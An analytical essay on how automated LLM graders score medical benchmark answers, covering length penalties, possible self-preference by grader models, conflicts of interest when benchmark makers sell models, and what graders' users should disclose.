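Test designers usually match people by their total score on the same test. This would be a mistake with a grader that might be biased on every criterion, because the totals would contain the same bias, and the method would find only the criteria that were more biased than the rest. Matching answers by the experts' scores avoids this, but it requires experts to agree on what makes an answer good. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in comparing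 versions of a benchmark in different languages. The language affects how well models perform, so it is unclear what equal ability would mean.

### Is a longer answer a better one?

Length is the clearest case where people can disagree about quality. The clinicians who answered the *WHBench* questions wrote 94 words on average, while models typically write 200 to 500. Maurya and colleagues used the clinicians' answers as references rather than scoring them, but their rubric shows how much credit a short answer could lose.

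Raw scores run from −58 to 92, a range of 150 points. Four criteria for completeness, such as covering follow-up and the patient's circumstances, account for 21 of those points. Two more, for citing guidelines and discussing social factors that affect health, account for another 10. Failing all six would lower an answer's score by about 21 percentage points. The grader also had instructions to fail a criterion unless the answer clearly and explicitly met it.

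There is a good case that this result would be fair. Leaving something out can harm a patient, and 14 of the 47 questions test for missing information. One example is failing to recommend follow-up for a woman who has not ovulated for a long time, which is linked to cancer of the womb. A patient who sees only the written answer cannot benefit from what the clinician knew but did not write.

There is also some evidence that doctors prefer the models' answers. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a comparison in which doctors wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of doctors rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher. The doctors who wrote answers more often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information they needed, which are more serious faults than brevity. The announcement does not say whether the panel knew who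 had written each answer, or how long the answers were.

The case against such rubrics is that they reward listing things over judging which of them matter. The blogger allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, criticises a scoring method that gives full credit if the correct diagnosis appears anywhere in a list of any length. A model that lists fifteen possible diagnoses would score higher than a doctor who names the three most likely and is occasionally wrong, even if the doctor's list is more useful.

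Doctors and models may also be doing different tasks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged about its first HealthBench test that doctors do not normally write chat-style answers. In a consultation, they can leave a detail for the next question. Maurya and colleagues told the models to cite guidelines, give doses and state how certain they were, but do not mention giving the clinicians the same instructions. It would be unfair to mark people down for omitting something that only the models were told to include.

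Several medical benchmarks try to balance coverage and brevity. *TeleMedBench* (2026) penalises a care plan for leaving out necessary care and for errors in any extra recommendations, so adding advice can lower the score. *MedRealMM* (2026) includes a length limit in its rubrics because the Chinese medical platform that supplied its cases wants doctors to reply concisely.

HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 test of answers to clinicians' questions, adjusts the score for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, gives the formula:

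adjusted score = s − c × (length − 2,000)

Here s is the original score, from 0 to 1, and length is in characters. On HealthBench Professional, c is 0.0000294, so every 1,000 characters above 2,000 lowers the score by about 3 points out of 100. The report also applies the formula to HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult cases from the first HealthBench, with a larger c that makes the reduction about 8 points per 1,000 characters. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters there, and it lost about 16 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 1,700, and it gained about 2.

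A 94-word answer has roughly 600 characters, so it would gain about 4 points on HealthBench Professional and 11 on HealthBench Hard. The scores of concise doctors therefore depend heavily on the value of c. The formula also deducts as much for a vital warning as for padding of the same length.

A lower score for a short answer is fair if every author had the same instructions and experts also mark the answer down without knowing who wrote it. If only the automated grader marks it down, the fault may lie in a rubric that gives points for things experts think the patient did not need. A human grader who followed that rubric would also favour the longer answer.

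### What a grader's user should disclose

Disclosure matters most when the company that runs a test also sells one of the products in it. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT for Clinicians, which runs on GPT-5.4, scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, compared with 43.7 for physicians. Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* points out that OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report in *MDIA* that the automated grader was also GPT-5.4, and they warn of a conflict of interest when a benchmark's provider also sells models.

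Another critic, the medical AI company OpenEvidence, complained that the first HealthBench mostly rewards arbitrary choices of style. Kucharski reports in *Benchmark bickering* that the complaint followed a study in which general models did better than specialist medical tools, including OpenEvidence's own. Cruz and Rey-Blanco also work for a company that sells medical AI, so both sides have commercial interests.

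OpenAI's defence is that doctors set the standard. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*, physicians wrote the conversations and rubrics and reviewed them in several stages. The doctors who supplied the human answers worked within their own specialties, with no time limit and full web access. About a third of the cases came from physicians deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, which should make the test harder for models.

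These strengths concern the questions and the rubrics, and do not show that GPT-5.4 applies the rubrics equally to every source. Base GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, so a self-preference of 3 points, about the size that some studies have found, would be enough to reverse their order. A bias of that size is too small to explain the 15-point lead over physicians. A preference for model-written text as strong as the one in the physics experiment could explain it, though nobody has shown that this grader has one.

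Publishing the grader's errors by source would help show whether it treats sources fairly. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a framework for automated test scoring that requires evidence of a program's agreement, severity and fairness, as it would for a human rater. For each source, users should report how many answers experts graded, what share of those were good, and how often the grader passed the good and the bad ones. Readers could then calculate how likely a passed answer from each source is to be good. They can't do this with a single agreement figure, like the one for the first HealthBench's grader.

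Users should also name the grader's exact version and family, and publish the full results from a second grader of another family. Maurya and colleagues did part of this. Their main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude models took the first two places. GPT-5.4 also graded the answers, but the paper reports only that the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92. With 22 models, a typical model could still move two or three places at that correlation, so readers cannot tell whether GPT-5.4 also ranked a Claude model first.

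The second grader should score every system in the comparison. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system, which runs on Google's Gemini models, scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This 3.2-point difference is almost as large as the system's 3.7-point lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians. Gemini 2.5 Pro may be more lenient with every system, or it may favour answers from its own model family. Only by having both graders score the rival systems too could we distinguish between these explanations.

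No fixed correction can convert one grader's scores into another's. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had Gemma-4-31B grade an open-weight OpenAI model on HealthBench. Gemma's scores were higher than OpenAI's own figures by 6.9 points on the full test and 11.6 on the hard cases, but 6.4 points lower on the criteria that several physicians had agreed on.

Readers also need to know who wrote the rubric, what instructions and length limits each source had, and who paid for the test. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents summarise medical evidence, is unusually open about these details. It states that its author drafted the rubrics, that physicians have not finished reviewing them, and that nobody has yet compared its graders with physicians. It also states that no company was involved, and it does not rank models whose scores are too close to distinguish.

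Independent groups can check some of this. *InclusionMed* (2026), an index of medical AI, reran eight benchmarks shortlisted from 388 and kept four, including HealthBench Professional. It then added a private test of diagnosis that makes up a fifth of the index. It names GPT-6.1 Sol as the grader of that test, so readers can see that one of the 22 models in the index also graded the others.
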